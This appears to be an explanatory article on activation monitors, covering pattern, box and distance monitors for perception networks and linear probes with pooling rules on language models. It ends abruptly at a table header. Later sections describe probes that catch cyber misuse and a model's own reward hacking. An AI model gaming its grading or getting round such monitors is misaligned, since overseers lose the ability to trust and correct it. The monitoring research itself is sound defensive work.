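# Monitoring neural networks by their internal activations: from vehicles and robots to language models

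## What is a monitor that reads a network's internal state?

A runtime monitor watches a machine-learning model in operation and raises an alarm when the model's output or behaviour should not be trusted. An activation monitor is a runtime monitor that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers working on cars, aircraft and robots attach such monitors to perception networks, which turn camera images and other sensor data into statements about the surroundings. An alarm there means that a statement such as "the runway is here" may be false. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use activation monitors to catch people who want help with an attack and to catch misbehaviour by the models themselves.

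### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and turns it into a new list. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) writes the network as a chain of functions, which for three layers is f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the input.

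Each number in a layer's list comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron with weights 3 and −1 that receives the numbers 2 and 4 computes 3×2 − 1×4 = 2 and outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the sum is −1 and it outputs 0. Each output is called an activation, and so is the whole list, or vector, that a layer produces. The weights stay fixed after training but the activations change with every input, so a monitor that has to judge a particular input reads the activations.

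A perception network runs once per image. The pixel values enter at the first layer, and in an object detector the last layer outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A camera that delivers ten frames a second therefore gives a monitor ten sets of activations a second. The early layers represent fine detail in the image, and the later layers represent something closer to an interpretation of it.

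A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer computes one vector for every token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 50 layers produces 50,000 vectors, each typically thousands of numbers long. The model also writes its answer one token at a time, computing new vectors as it goes, so a monitor can raise an alarm in the middle of a sentence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives a new harm score after each token of a conversation, whether it comes from the user or the model.

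Activations carry rich information about what a model is computing, but people can't understand it by reading the raw numbers, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Why anyone needs a monitor

Safety engineers normally prefer to remove faults before a system goes into service. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why this is not enough for perception networks. A network learns from examples, so nobody has written down exactly what it should do. Its reasoning is hard to trace, and it can be wrong with high confidence. There are also too many possible images to test the whole operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work.

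That last property is easy to reproduce. Cheng and his co-authors trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. No picture showed a digit, so a good classifier would have given each digit a low probability. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the network gave one digit a probability between 0.95 and 1. This happens partly because the final step of such classifiers, the softmax function, rescales the last layer's numbers so that they are positive and add up to one. The network has no output for "none of these", so all the probability is divided among the ten digits.

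A monitor also cannot check a perception network's output against the correct answer. Conventional monitors can often measure what they check, as a speed limiter measures speed. But the perception network's job is to find out whether a pedestrian is standing in the road, and Cheng and colleagues point out that no reference answer exists at run time. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as a second sensor that disagrees, an object that appears to move in a physically impossible way, a detection that vanishes from one frame to the next, or unusual activations in the network itself.

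Language models have a related problem. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that current training methods are not robust enough to rely on. A fluent and technically correct answer may be the failure, because a working exploit is useful both to a defender testing a server and to an attacker breaking into it.

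Engineers can write a monitoring rule for a mobile robot by hand, such as one that compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser senses. Nobody can write such a rule for, say, the 417th number in a hidden layer. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty as the reason the rules in neural network monitors come from data.

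### Input, internal state, output

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues distinguish networks that have learned to report their own uncertainty from external monitors, which are separate components that a different team can add later without retraining the network. They then sort external monitors mainly by where each one reads from.

A monitor on the input examines the image before the network processes it. For example, classical signal processing can detect water droplets on a lens. A more elaborate method trains a second network to compress and rebuild ordinary images, then treats any image it rebuilds badly as abnormal. These monitors are easy to engineer because they do not depend on the perception network, but this independence also limits them. Two networks trained on the same images can still fail on different inputs, so the image alone is not enough to determine whether a particular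 network will fail on it.

Output monitors check the output that the rest of the vehicle acts on. They may reject detections with low confidence scores, or flag a car that disappears and reappears between frames. They need little computation, but the output holds much less detail than the layers before it, and confidence scores have the weakness that the clothing pictures showed. According to the survey, score-based methods do well at spotting unusual inputs but appear to do worse at spotting the network's mistakes.

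The internal state lies between the two and reflects both the input and what this particular network makes of it, which is the main argument for reading it. The price is a set of choices with no settled answers. Somebody has to pick the layer and then a way to summarise thousands of numbers, and the survey found that different choices win on different datasets. It also warns that the published evidence is too inconsistent for firm conclusions about which methods work. (One further group of monitors sits outside the scheme and checks the network against another sensor, for instance a laser scanner.)

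Monitors for language models are usually divided more coarsely, into text monitors and activation monitors. A text monitor reads the model's input and output, and is usually a second language model. It can be precise, but if it is about as capable as the model it monitors, it can double the cost of every conversation. An activation monitor reuses numbers that the model has already computed. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has. They concede that probes, the small classifiers that developers train on activations to recognise one labelled property, have tended to be less accurate on their own than a language model doing the same job.

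### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

Many monitors turn their evidence into a score, and an alarm goes off when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of truly bad cases that set off the alarm; statisticians call it recall or the true positive rate. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that do so. Take an invented monitor that scores 1,000 cases between 0 and 1, of which 20 are bad and 980 harmless:

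| Threshold | Bad cases flagged (of 20) | Detection rate | Harmless cases flagged (of 980) | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 95% | 147 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 80% | 49 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 10 | 50% | 10 | 1% |

Every row shows the same monitor. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 prevents 137 false alarms but misses nine more bad cases. Changing the threshold can't reduce both false alarms and missed bad cases at once; that requires a better monitor. In the middle row, the false-alarm rate is only 5%, but 49 of the 65 alarms are false because harmless cases are so much more common than bad ones.

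Accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor judges correctly, hides most of this. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 980 of 1,000 cases, the same as the monitor in the bottom row, which catches half of the bad cases. Ferreira et al. therefore caution against using accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

To compare monitors without fixing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic). It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. The example has 20 × 980 = 19,600 such pairs, so if the bad case scores higher in 18,620 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. That value is compatible with every row of the table, including the one in which the monitor misses half of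 the bad cases. The AUROC can therefore overstate how well a monitor performs when it has to run at a very low false-alarm rate.

Developers usually decide how many false alarms they will accept, then measure the detection rate at that limit. Work on perception often reports the detection rate at 5% false alarms. Alfano and colleagues chose the same figure and caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test. However, they counted false alarms by whole agent transcript and detections by passage within a transcript, so the two percentages have different alarm units, meaning the item that a single alarm applies to. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests a probe on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4, sets a far stricter limit, allowing the system to refuse at most 0.1% of ordinary conversations. That rate would amount to about one false alarm among the 980 harmless cases above.

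The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which changes over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that because the model was more skilled at cyberattacks, the company chose a wider safety margin for its misuse classifiers, knowing they would continue to block some harmless requests.

### A runway detector and a chatbot

Dario and colleagues built an activation monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor reads the last layer before the output. They first ran the network on its training images, kept only the activations from correct detections, and enclosed these in boxes, which are ranges of permitted values. At run time, the monitor rejects a detection whose activations fall outside the boxes.

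Kramár and colleagues describe training probes for Google's Gemini on two sets of prompts, requests for help in a cyberattack and harmless requests. The researchers record the activations that each prompt produces in a middle layer of the model and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. Google now runs such probes in the public versions of Gemini. According to SC World's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic's cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5 screen activations first, and a second classifier makes the final decision on flagged traffic. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first stage of the system that monitors the company's own models for unauthorised behaviour.

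The runway monitor has a record of normal cases and no examples of failure, so its alarm means only that the present case is different. This suits a field in which nobody can list the failures in advance, since the training images may not include an overturned truck or a dog on the road. But harmless novelty can also set off the alarm. A Gemini probe is trained on both harmful and harmless prompts, and its alarm means that a prompt resembles those that somebody labelled as harmful. Unfamiliarity would be a poor sign of harm, because requests for a cyberattack look very much like the everyday requests of people who defend computer systems, and somewhat like ordinary programming questions.

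Monitors in vehicles and robots usually learn from normal data, while probes on language models usually learn from labelled examples of what is bad. Some perception monitors, however, learn from labelled failures. One uses recordings of earlier handovers to predict when a self-driving car will hand back control. Producing labels for probes takes a lot of work. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled passages. A language model labelled them by working through a fixed set of policy questions. If the possible answers led to different verdicts, the passage stayed unlabelled and the probe did not learn directly from it.

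## How do activation monitors in vehicles and robots work?

Most activation monitors for perception networks are built in the same way. After training, engineers run the network on its training images and record the activations of a chosen layer. They usually condense this record into a small summary, such as a set of patterns, a few boxes that enclose the recorded values, or an average with a measure of spread. In operation, the monitor compares each new set of activations with the summary and raises an alarm when the two don't match. The methods differ mainly in how much of the record they keep.

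### Patterns of active neurons

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. They read a layer near the output, where neurons tend to respond to high-level features of the image. Its neurons use the ReLU function, so each one outputs either zero, which the monitor records as 0, or a positive number, which it records as 1. The activations of a 40-neuron layer thus become a string of 40 binary digits.

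The monitor keeps a separate set of patterns for each class. The set for "car" holds the patterns from every training image of a car that the network classified correctly. When the network assigns a new input to a class at run time, the monitor checks whether the input's pattern is in that class's set. If it isn't, the monitor warns that nothing similar in the training data supports the decision. This might happen, for example, when the network mistakes a scooter for a car.

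Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because forty neurons allow 2⁴⁰ patterns, about a trillion, and the training images produce only a tiny fraction of them. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ (gamma) positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is called the Hamming distance.

If the training images of one class produce activations such as (0, 0, 1.7) and (0, 0, 0.4) in a layer of three neurons, both reduce to the pattern 001.

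| γ | Patterns accepted | Patterns that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | the other seven |
| 1 | 001, 000, 011, 101 | 010, 100, 110, 111 |
| 2 | all except 110 | 110 |
| 3 | all eight | none |

A new image with activations (0.6, 0, 2.1) has the pattern 101, so the monitor raises an alarm at γ = 0 but not at γ = 1. At γ = 3 it can never raise an alarm. In a larger layer, the same γ covers a smaller share of the possible patterns. With 40 neurons, γ = 2 adds 820 patterns around each recorded one, out of about 1.1 trillion possible patterns.

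The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that checks one neuron after another and merges branches that continue in the same way. A lookup follows a single path, so the time it takes is proportional to the number of neurons, regardless of how many patterns are stored. The program can also enlarge the set easily by adding, for each neuron, a copy of the original set in which that neuron may be on or off. Starting from 001, this gives ?01, 0?1 and 00?, which together cover the four patterns accepted at γ = 1.

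In practice, such diagrams can handle only about 200 neurons. For wider layers, the monitor tracks only the neurons that most influence the class's score, as measured by the derivative of that score with respect to each neuron's activation. In the layer directly before the output, this derivative is usually the weight that connects the neuron to the class.

The diagram contains every pattern recorded from correctly classified training images, so an alarm always means that the current pattern is absent from that record. The monitor's designers expect this certainty to make it easier to certify than a monitor that rests on a statistical claim. But the network's answer may still be right when an alarm occurs, and how often this happens has to be measured.

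### What the tolerance costs

The same paper tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For each γ, the paper reports how many images raised an alarm and what share of those the network had misclassified. The detection rate can be calculated from these figures.

Suppose there are 10,000 images, of which the network gets 119 wrong. At γ = 0 the monitor flags 7.66% of the images, or 766. The network had misclassified 10.70% of these, or 82. The monitor therefore catches 82 of 119 errors, which is 69%. The other 684 alarms are false and amount to 6.8% of all images. The same steps give the remaining rows:

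| γ | Alarms per 10,000 images | Errors caught (of 119) | Detection rate | False alarms | Share of all images falsely flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 684 | 6.8% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 157 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 41 | 0.4% |

(The false-alarm rate proper divides by the 9,881 correctly classified images instead of all 10,000. This changes only the first row, to 6.9%.)

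The monitor is clearly better than chance. It catches 82 errors by flagging 766 images, while flagging the same number at random would catch about nine. The paper highlights γ = 2, where the monitor raises no alarm for 99.4% of the images and nearly a third of its alarms correspond to real errors. At that setting, however, it misses 100 of the 119 errors. Moving from γ = 0 to γ = 2 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 17 and errors caught by a factor of about four.

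These results are for images of the same kind as the training data. The researchers also used validation images to choose γ, raising it until an alarm was reasonably likely to coincide with a mistake, so the figures may slightly overstate the monitor's performance. The same calculation isn't possible for a second experiment, on German traffic signs, because the monitor covered only the stop sign, while the published error rate is for the whole network.

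According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a team from universities and industry replaced the decision diagram in 2023 with a plain array of all the patterns. A graphics processor compares a new pattern with every stored one in parallel and counts the differences. The tutorial ranks the resulting detectors among the best of their time. Another extension gives each neuron two binary digits, enough to distinguish four ranges of activation, but the Hamming distance then no longer has a clear meaning. If the ranges are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, the two middle ones are neighbours but differ in both digits.

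### Boxes around normal values

An on-off pattern treats an activation of 0.1 and one of 50 as the same. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the range of each neuron instead. For one class in their worked example, a layer of two neurons produced these five vectors on the training data:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The smallest box around them spans 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new vector (0.03, 0.35) lies inside the box. If the vector is instead (0.03, 0.45), the monitor rejects the network's answer because the second number is above 0.39.

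A single box per class often includes areas far from any training vector. In the example, the other class's vectors lie in a box from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first coordinate and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. If both groups belonged to one class, a box around all of them would also accept (0.45, 0.30), which is far from every training vector. The method therefore sorts each class's vectors into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. It adds clusters until another one brings little improvement, then draws one box per cluster. At run time the monitor checks only the boxes of the class that the network predicted, so a vector outside them raises an alarm even if it is inside another class's box.

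A box stores only two numbers per neuron, however many training images it covers. In the paper's tests, monitoring several layers took less than a millisecond per image. On MNIST, building boxes for four layers took about 8 seconds, after a clustering step of nearly 160 seconds, and checking 10,000 images took 2 seconds. The pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the images for just one layer, and it ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

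Boxes were a better choice than balls or "octagons", which are boxes with additional diagonal limits for each pair of neurons. Balls were too coarse because they have the same radius in every direction, while neurons have different ranges. Octagons took 121 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for boxes. Boxes in four layers also detected more than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) considered other shapes as well in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* and again chose boxes, partly because they take little memory to store and little computation to check.

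According to the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, another group developed the box monitor independently and for a different purpose. They wanted to prove that a network can't produce certain dangerous outputs. For a large network, such a proof is infeasible if it must cover every possible image. It is much easier to start at a late layer and assume that every activation there stays within its recorded range. The proof then covers only the remaining layers, and the monitor checks the assumption while the system runs. If an activation leaves its range, the guarantee no longer applies to that image.

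Box monitors are still in use, now often on object detectors. Wu, He and colleagues (2024) developed them for real-time detectors in *BAM*, and the runway monitor of Dario and colleagues checks a small version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of fast object detectors. The monitor checks each detection separately, using one activation vector per detection, so it cannot catch objects the network misses entirely.

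*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version for image classifiers. The original box monitor gave only a yes or a no. The newer one counts the values that fall outside the nearest box, or adds up how far outside they are. In the two-neuron example, the vector (0.03, 0.45) gets a count of 1 and a distance of 0.06, while (0.10, 0.45) gets a count of 2 and a distance of 0.12. With a graded score, engineers can set the threshold afterwards without rebuilding the boxes.

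When the network splits its probability between classes, the monitor can compute a score for every class, weight each score by that class's probability, and add the results. If the network gives one class 70% and another 30%, and the image violates 2 of the first class's limits and 12 of the second's, the combined score is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also extended the boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, and moving an object slightly changes many of them. The monitor therefore summarises each grid by its smallest and largest values and the share of its values that are positive.

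### Distances from the training data

A box checks each neuron separately, so it misses unusual combinations of values. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, an image that pushes one far up and the other far down is odd, even if both values are within their usual ranges.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, took such relations into account with the Mahalanobis distance. Their score for an input x is

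M(x) = max over c of [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

Here f(x) is the vector of activations and μ_c is the average vector for the training images in class c. The covariance matrix Σ, which all classes share, describes how much each neuron varies around its class average and which neurons vary together. Multiplying by its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. The maximum selects the nearest class. The score M(x) is zero at a class average and becomes more negative further away, so the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

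Suppose the two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. One image deviates from the class average by (2, 2) and another by (2, −2). Both are equally far from the average by ordinary distance. Each value is two standard deviations from the average, so a box that allowed three in each direction would accept both images. But the scores are about −4.2 for the first image and −80 for the second.

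The formula suits data in which each class forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud and all the clouds have the same shape. The paper justifies this assumption by showing that such clouds would lead to the kind of softmax classifier these networks use. But a softmax classifier can also work well on clouds of other shapes, so its use doesn't show that the activations fit the assumption, and the paper says only that they "might". Yahiaoui and colleagues identify this assumption as the method's weak point.

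In one of the original tests, a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, was given pictures of house numbers. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of the normal photographs, softmax confidence detected 32% of the house numbers, and the Mahalanobis score from the last layer detected 55%. A weighted sum of the scores from several layers detected 91%. Slightly adjusting the input image to raise the score brought this to 96%.

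Nearest-neighbour monitors store the training vectors and measure how far a new vector is from the closest ones, for example from the tenth closest. They can follow any arrangement of the data because they assume no particular shape, but their memory use grows with the training set. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, one box requires storing 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix about 4.2 million, and 60,000 training vectors about 123 million.

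Which of the two distances works better depends on the data. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) compared them in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, using each to flag objects from classes that were not in an object detector's training data. On a detector trained on everyday photographs, the standard Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.58, not much better than guessing, while the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.85. On a detector trained on driving scenes, the two were nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.90.

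PLUM is a current distance method. It takes the activations from the part of the image inside a detected object's frame, scales them to unit length and computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. It then ranks that distance only within a group of training detections that are similar in size and match the object in whether they touch the edge of the image. The groups are needed because small or cut-off objects give different scores even when they belong to a familiar class. On the driving data, a 5% threshold flagged up to 36.6% of the familiar objects in some groups when all detections shared one ranking, compared with 5.8% in the worst group when each had its own.

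In one example, the detector mistook a giraffe for a horse with a confidence of 0.96. PLUM gave the detection a rank of 0.002, meaning only about 0.2% of comparable training detections looked as unusual. A real horse had a rank of 0.92. Without any training on unfamiliar objects, PLUM reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the everyday photographs and 0.95 on the driving scenes in the same comparison. It can still fail when an unknown object closely resembles a known one. For example, a zebra that looked like a horse passed the test.

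### Agreement between layers

A monitor can check several layers separately. Henzinger and colleagues gave each layer its own boxes and raised an alarm if any layer's vector fell outside them. Monitoring more layers this way can only add alarms, and in their MNIST test most of the additional alarms were correct. They decided against a single box monitor over all layers together, which would have captured relations between layers, because they judged those relations less important and feared that clustering would work poorly on such long vectors.

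Layer-agreement monitors check whether different layers of a network lead to consistent decisions. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes one such tool, Dissector. A middle layer doesn't output a class, so developers train a small classifier on its activations to find out which class they favour. If the evidence for "bus" builds steadily from layer to layer, the final answer "bus" deserves some trust. If the middle layers favour "truck" and the answer changes to "bus" only at the end, there is reason to doubt it, even when the final confidence is high.

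The survey also lists a method that traces the network's internal representations back to the input image to map the regions that mattered for the decision. It then compares this map with those of training images in the same class. The map could differ noticeably from the others if, for example, the network recognised a car mainly by the road beneath it.

Monitoring several layers reduces the need to find the best one, but it adds computation, which can be a problem in a vehicle that has to process many images per second.

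### Choosing the layer, the neurons and the coarseness

The early pattern and box monitors used late layers, on the grounds that these hold the most meaningful features. Later evidence for this choice is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the last layer did, so they combined several layers.

In tests by Yahiaoui and colleagues, whether adding earlier layers to a monitor helped depended on how unfamiliar the images were. On CIFAR-10, adding them raised the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.955 for images very different from the training data, such as digits and textures. On CIFAR-100, adding them lowered the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.762 for images that resembled the training data. The researchers attribute this to early layers responding to edges, colours and textures, which help to tell a photograph from a digit but are much the same in two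 photographs of different animals.

Lee, Park and Kang tested the layers of one detector systematically. Its backbone extracts general features from the image, and the layers after the backbone exist only to find and name the known classes. The table gives the AUROC of their monitor at each point, from early to late:

| Layer | Everyday photographs | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 2 | 0.868 | 0.896 |
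| Backbone, stage 3 | 0.884 | 0.923 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 0.897 | 0.949 |
| Backbone, stage 5 (last) | 0.930 | 0.963 |
| Feature pyramid | 0.823 | not measured |
| First fully connected layer | 0.602 | 0.882 |
| Second fully connected layer | 0.650 | 0.866 |
| Class scores | 0.769 | 0.841 |

Performance rises through the backbone and drops after it. The paper's explanation is that training a network to tell known classes apart doesn't require it to preserve what distinguishes an unknown object, so the later layers can discard that information. This is plausible, and a second detector with a different design showed the same drop. But the finding may not apply to every monitor. Dario and colleagues read the class scores of their runway detector, the last row of the table, to catch the network's mistakes, and a layer that reveals unknown objects poorly may still be useful for that.

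Researchers also haven't settled which neurons to monitor. The early pattern monitors kept the neurons with the most influence on a class. Henzinger and colleagues watched the whole layer, although they suspected that only some neurons matter for a given class. Another approach, in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, selects neurons that are always positive or always negative for a class and raises an alarm when too many of them leave their bounds. The best way to summarise the neurons also varies. In the tests of Yahiaoui and colleagues, the share of positive positions was the best single summary for very different images on CIFAR-10 but the worst for similar images on CIFAR-100.

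A monitor's coarseness is how far it generalises beyond the exact values it has seen. In a pattern monitor, γ sets the coarseness. In a box monitor, it depends on the number of clusters and a factor by which the designer can enlarge every box. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on five of the ten digits and found that enlarging the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed every false alarm on those digits, but the monitor then missed some novel inputs. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they used fewer clusters and made the boxes 10% larger.

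They also suggest interpreting a false alarm by how far the vector lies outside the box. If it lies just outside, the box is probably too tight. If it lies far away, the training data probably lack images of that kind, and enlarging the box would only hide the gap. Using more clusters makes the boxes tighter, which helped Yahiaoui and colleagues on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer images, it slightly hurt the detection of similar images, because the limits of a small cluster depend on only a few examples.

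Designers usually leave misclassified training images out of the record. Some also build monitors whose verdict provably stays the same under small, bounded changes to the input.

Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidelines on which layer or technique to use in which situation. In an earlier study, some of them tested published monitors, and several performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. The choices also affect one another, so a designer can't simply make them one at a time. On the everyday photographs, Lee, Park and Kang started from the second fully connected layer with a single common ranking. Moving to the last backbone stage raised the AUROC by 0.157, ranking by size and edge contact raised it by 0.065, and doing both raised it by 0.345. With the common ranking, the class scores had even seemed better to monitor than the backbone.

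## How do probes on a language model work?

The designer of a probe has fewer of these choices to make. Training on labelled examples determines how much each neuron counts, so nobody has to pick neurons by hand or decide how far to stretch a box. The designer still has to choose the layer, and language adds a new difficulty because a conversation produces thousands of activation vectors, which the probe has to turn into one verdict.

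### From labelled text to a score

Developers build most probes, including Google's for Gemini, by training a small classifier on one layer's activations from labelled prompts or conversations. They then choose a threshold with labelled examples left out of training.

The simplest classifier is the linear probe. It multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

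Here x₁ to x_d are the activations for one token, w₁ to w_d are the weights and b is a constant. In vector notation the formula is s = wᵀx + b. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability of harm.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons, and training has given the probe the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1. A request for help breaking into a server produces the activations (1.5, 0.2, 0.8). Its score is 2×1.5 − 1×0.2 + 0.5×0.8 − 1 = 2.2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.90. A question about choosing a firewall produces (0.3, 0.9, 0.4), which gives a score of −1.1 and a probability of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first request raises an alarm. A real probe works the same way but has thousands of weights.

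The vectors that score zero form a flat boundary between those the probe classifies as harmful and those it classifies as harmless. Unlike a box monitor, a linear probe doesn't enclose the normal activations, so a strange input whose activations fall far out on the harmless side gets a very low score.

Developers usually find the probe's weights by minimising the binary cross-entropy, a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. The loss is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the probe's probability that the example is harmful. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05 if the example is harmful and 3.0 if it is harmless. The training program repeatedly adjusts the probe's weights to lower the average loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

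Kramár and colleagues made 1,000 such passes through their training data. They also trained every design from 100 different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on separate validation data. The best starting point lowered the weighted test error by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical one. The difference between the simplest and best designs was 13 times as large.

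A probe doesn't always need this kind of training. Developers can average the activations for the bad examples and for the harmless ones, then use the difference between the two averages as the weights. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a probe first built this way from simple synthetic examples of code. It is meant to detect misconduct by the model itself, specifically reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, for instance by copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem. According to Goodfire, the resulting probes caught cases that a language model reading the agent's written reasoning had missed.

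The best layer to probe is usually near the middle of the model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared the layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers. They repeatedly trained a probe on four fifths of their training data and tested it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose until layer 30 and then declined slowly. They used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier round of the same test. The object detector that Lee, Park and Kang examined also had its most useful layer well before the output, but the decline after that layer was much steeper.

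Developers choose the threshold by weighing false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as the share of attacks missed. Lowering the threshold to catch another 5% of the attacks was therefore worthwhile only if it added false alarms on less than 0.5% of ordinary prompts.

### Turning many token scores into one

The runway monitor gets one activation vector for each detection, so one comparison decides whether to raise an alarm. A linear probe on a language model produces a score for each token, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 scores. Combining them into one score is called pooling. Some perception monitors similarly summarise the grid of activations in a convolutional layer, but the image determines the size of that grid. A conversation may have ten tokens or a million, and the harmful part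 may be anywhere in it.

Suppose a text has a harmful passage of 10 tokens among 10,000 harmless ones. Each harmful token scores 4, each harmless token scores −2, and the monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0.

The simplest rule is the mean:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ wᵀxⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation vector of token j and n is the number of tokens. The pooled score in the example is (10×4 − 10,000×2) / 10,010 = −1.994. Without the harmful passage it would be −2, so the passage changes the score by only 0.006, and ordinary variation between harmless conversations would hide it. In a short prompt with 10 harmful and 10 harmless tokens, the mean would be 1 and the monitor would raise an alarm.

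For a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as averaging the activation vectors and scoring the average. But scoring the tokens separately lets developers see which words contributed most. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the token scores to draw heatmaps of the text.

An exponential moving average follows the scores through the text and gives recent tokens more weight:

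EMAⱼ = α wᵀxⱼ + (1 − α) EMAⱼ₋₁, starting from EMA₀ = 0

The pooled score is the highest value this average reaches. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used, the current token has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In the example, the average is −2 before the harmful passage. It rises to 1 after the first harmful token, to 2.5 after the second, and to 3.99 by the tenth.

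Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. A small neural network first transforms each activation vector xⱼ into a new vector yⱼ. The probe then has one or more heads, each with two learned vectors. The query q determines how much weight a token gets, and the value v determines how harmful the token looks. With H heads, the score is

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕᵀyⱼ) · (vₕᵀyⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕᵀyⱼ) ]

Each head computes a weighted average over the tokens, and the probe adds up the heads' outputs. Suppose there is one head, and qᵀy is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the others. Each harmful token then has a weight of e⁵, about 148 times that of a harmless token. The pooled score is 3.62 with 100 harmless tokens but falls to −1.22 with 10,000, because the harmless tokens then have more total weight than the harmful ones.

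MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ vₕᵀyⱼ

Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, so additional harmless text can't lower the score, but one misleading token can determine what a head contributes.

The maximum of rolling means is a compromise. The probe moves a window along the text, computes the attention-weighted average inside the window, and keeps the highest result:

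v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ, with j running from t − w + 1 to t, and f = maxₜ v̄ₜ

Here αⱼ is the attention weight of token j, vⱼ is its value score and w is the length of the window. Kramár and colleagues used 10 heads and windows of 10 tokens by default, and chose this design for their further experiments.

The table shows the result of each rule on three conversations of 10,010 tokens. In the last conversation, every token is harmless, but one happens to score 4. The attention-based rules have one head, which gives this token no extra attention weight.

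| Pooling rule | All tokens score −2 | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
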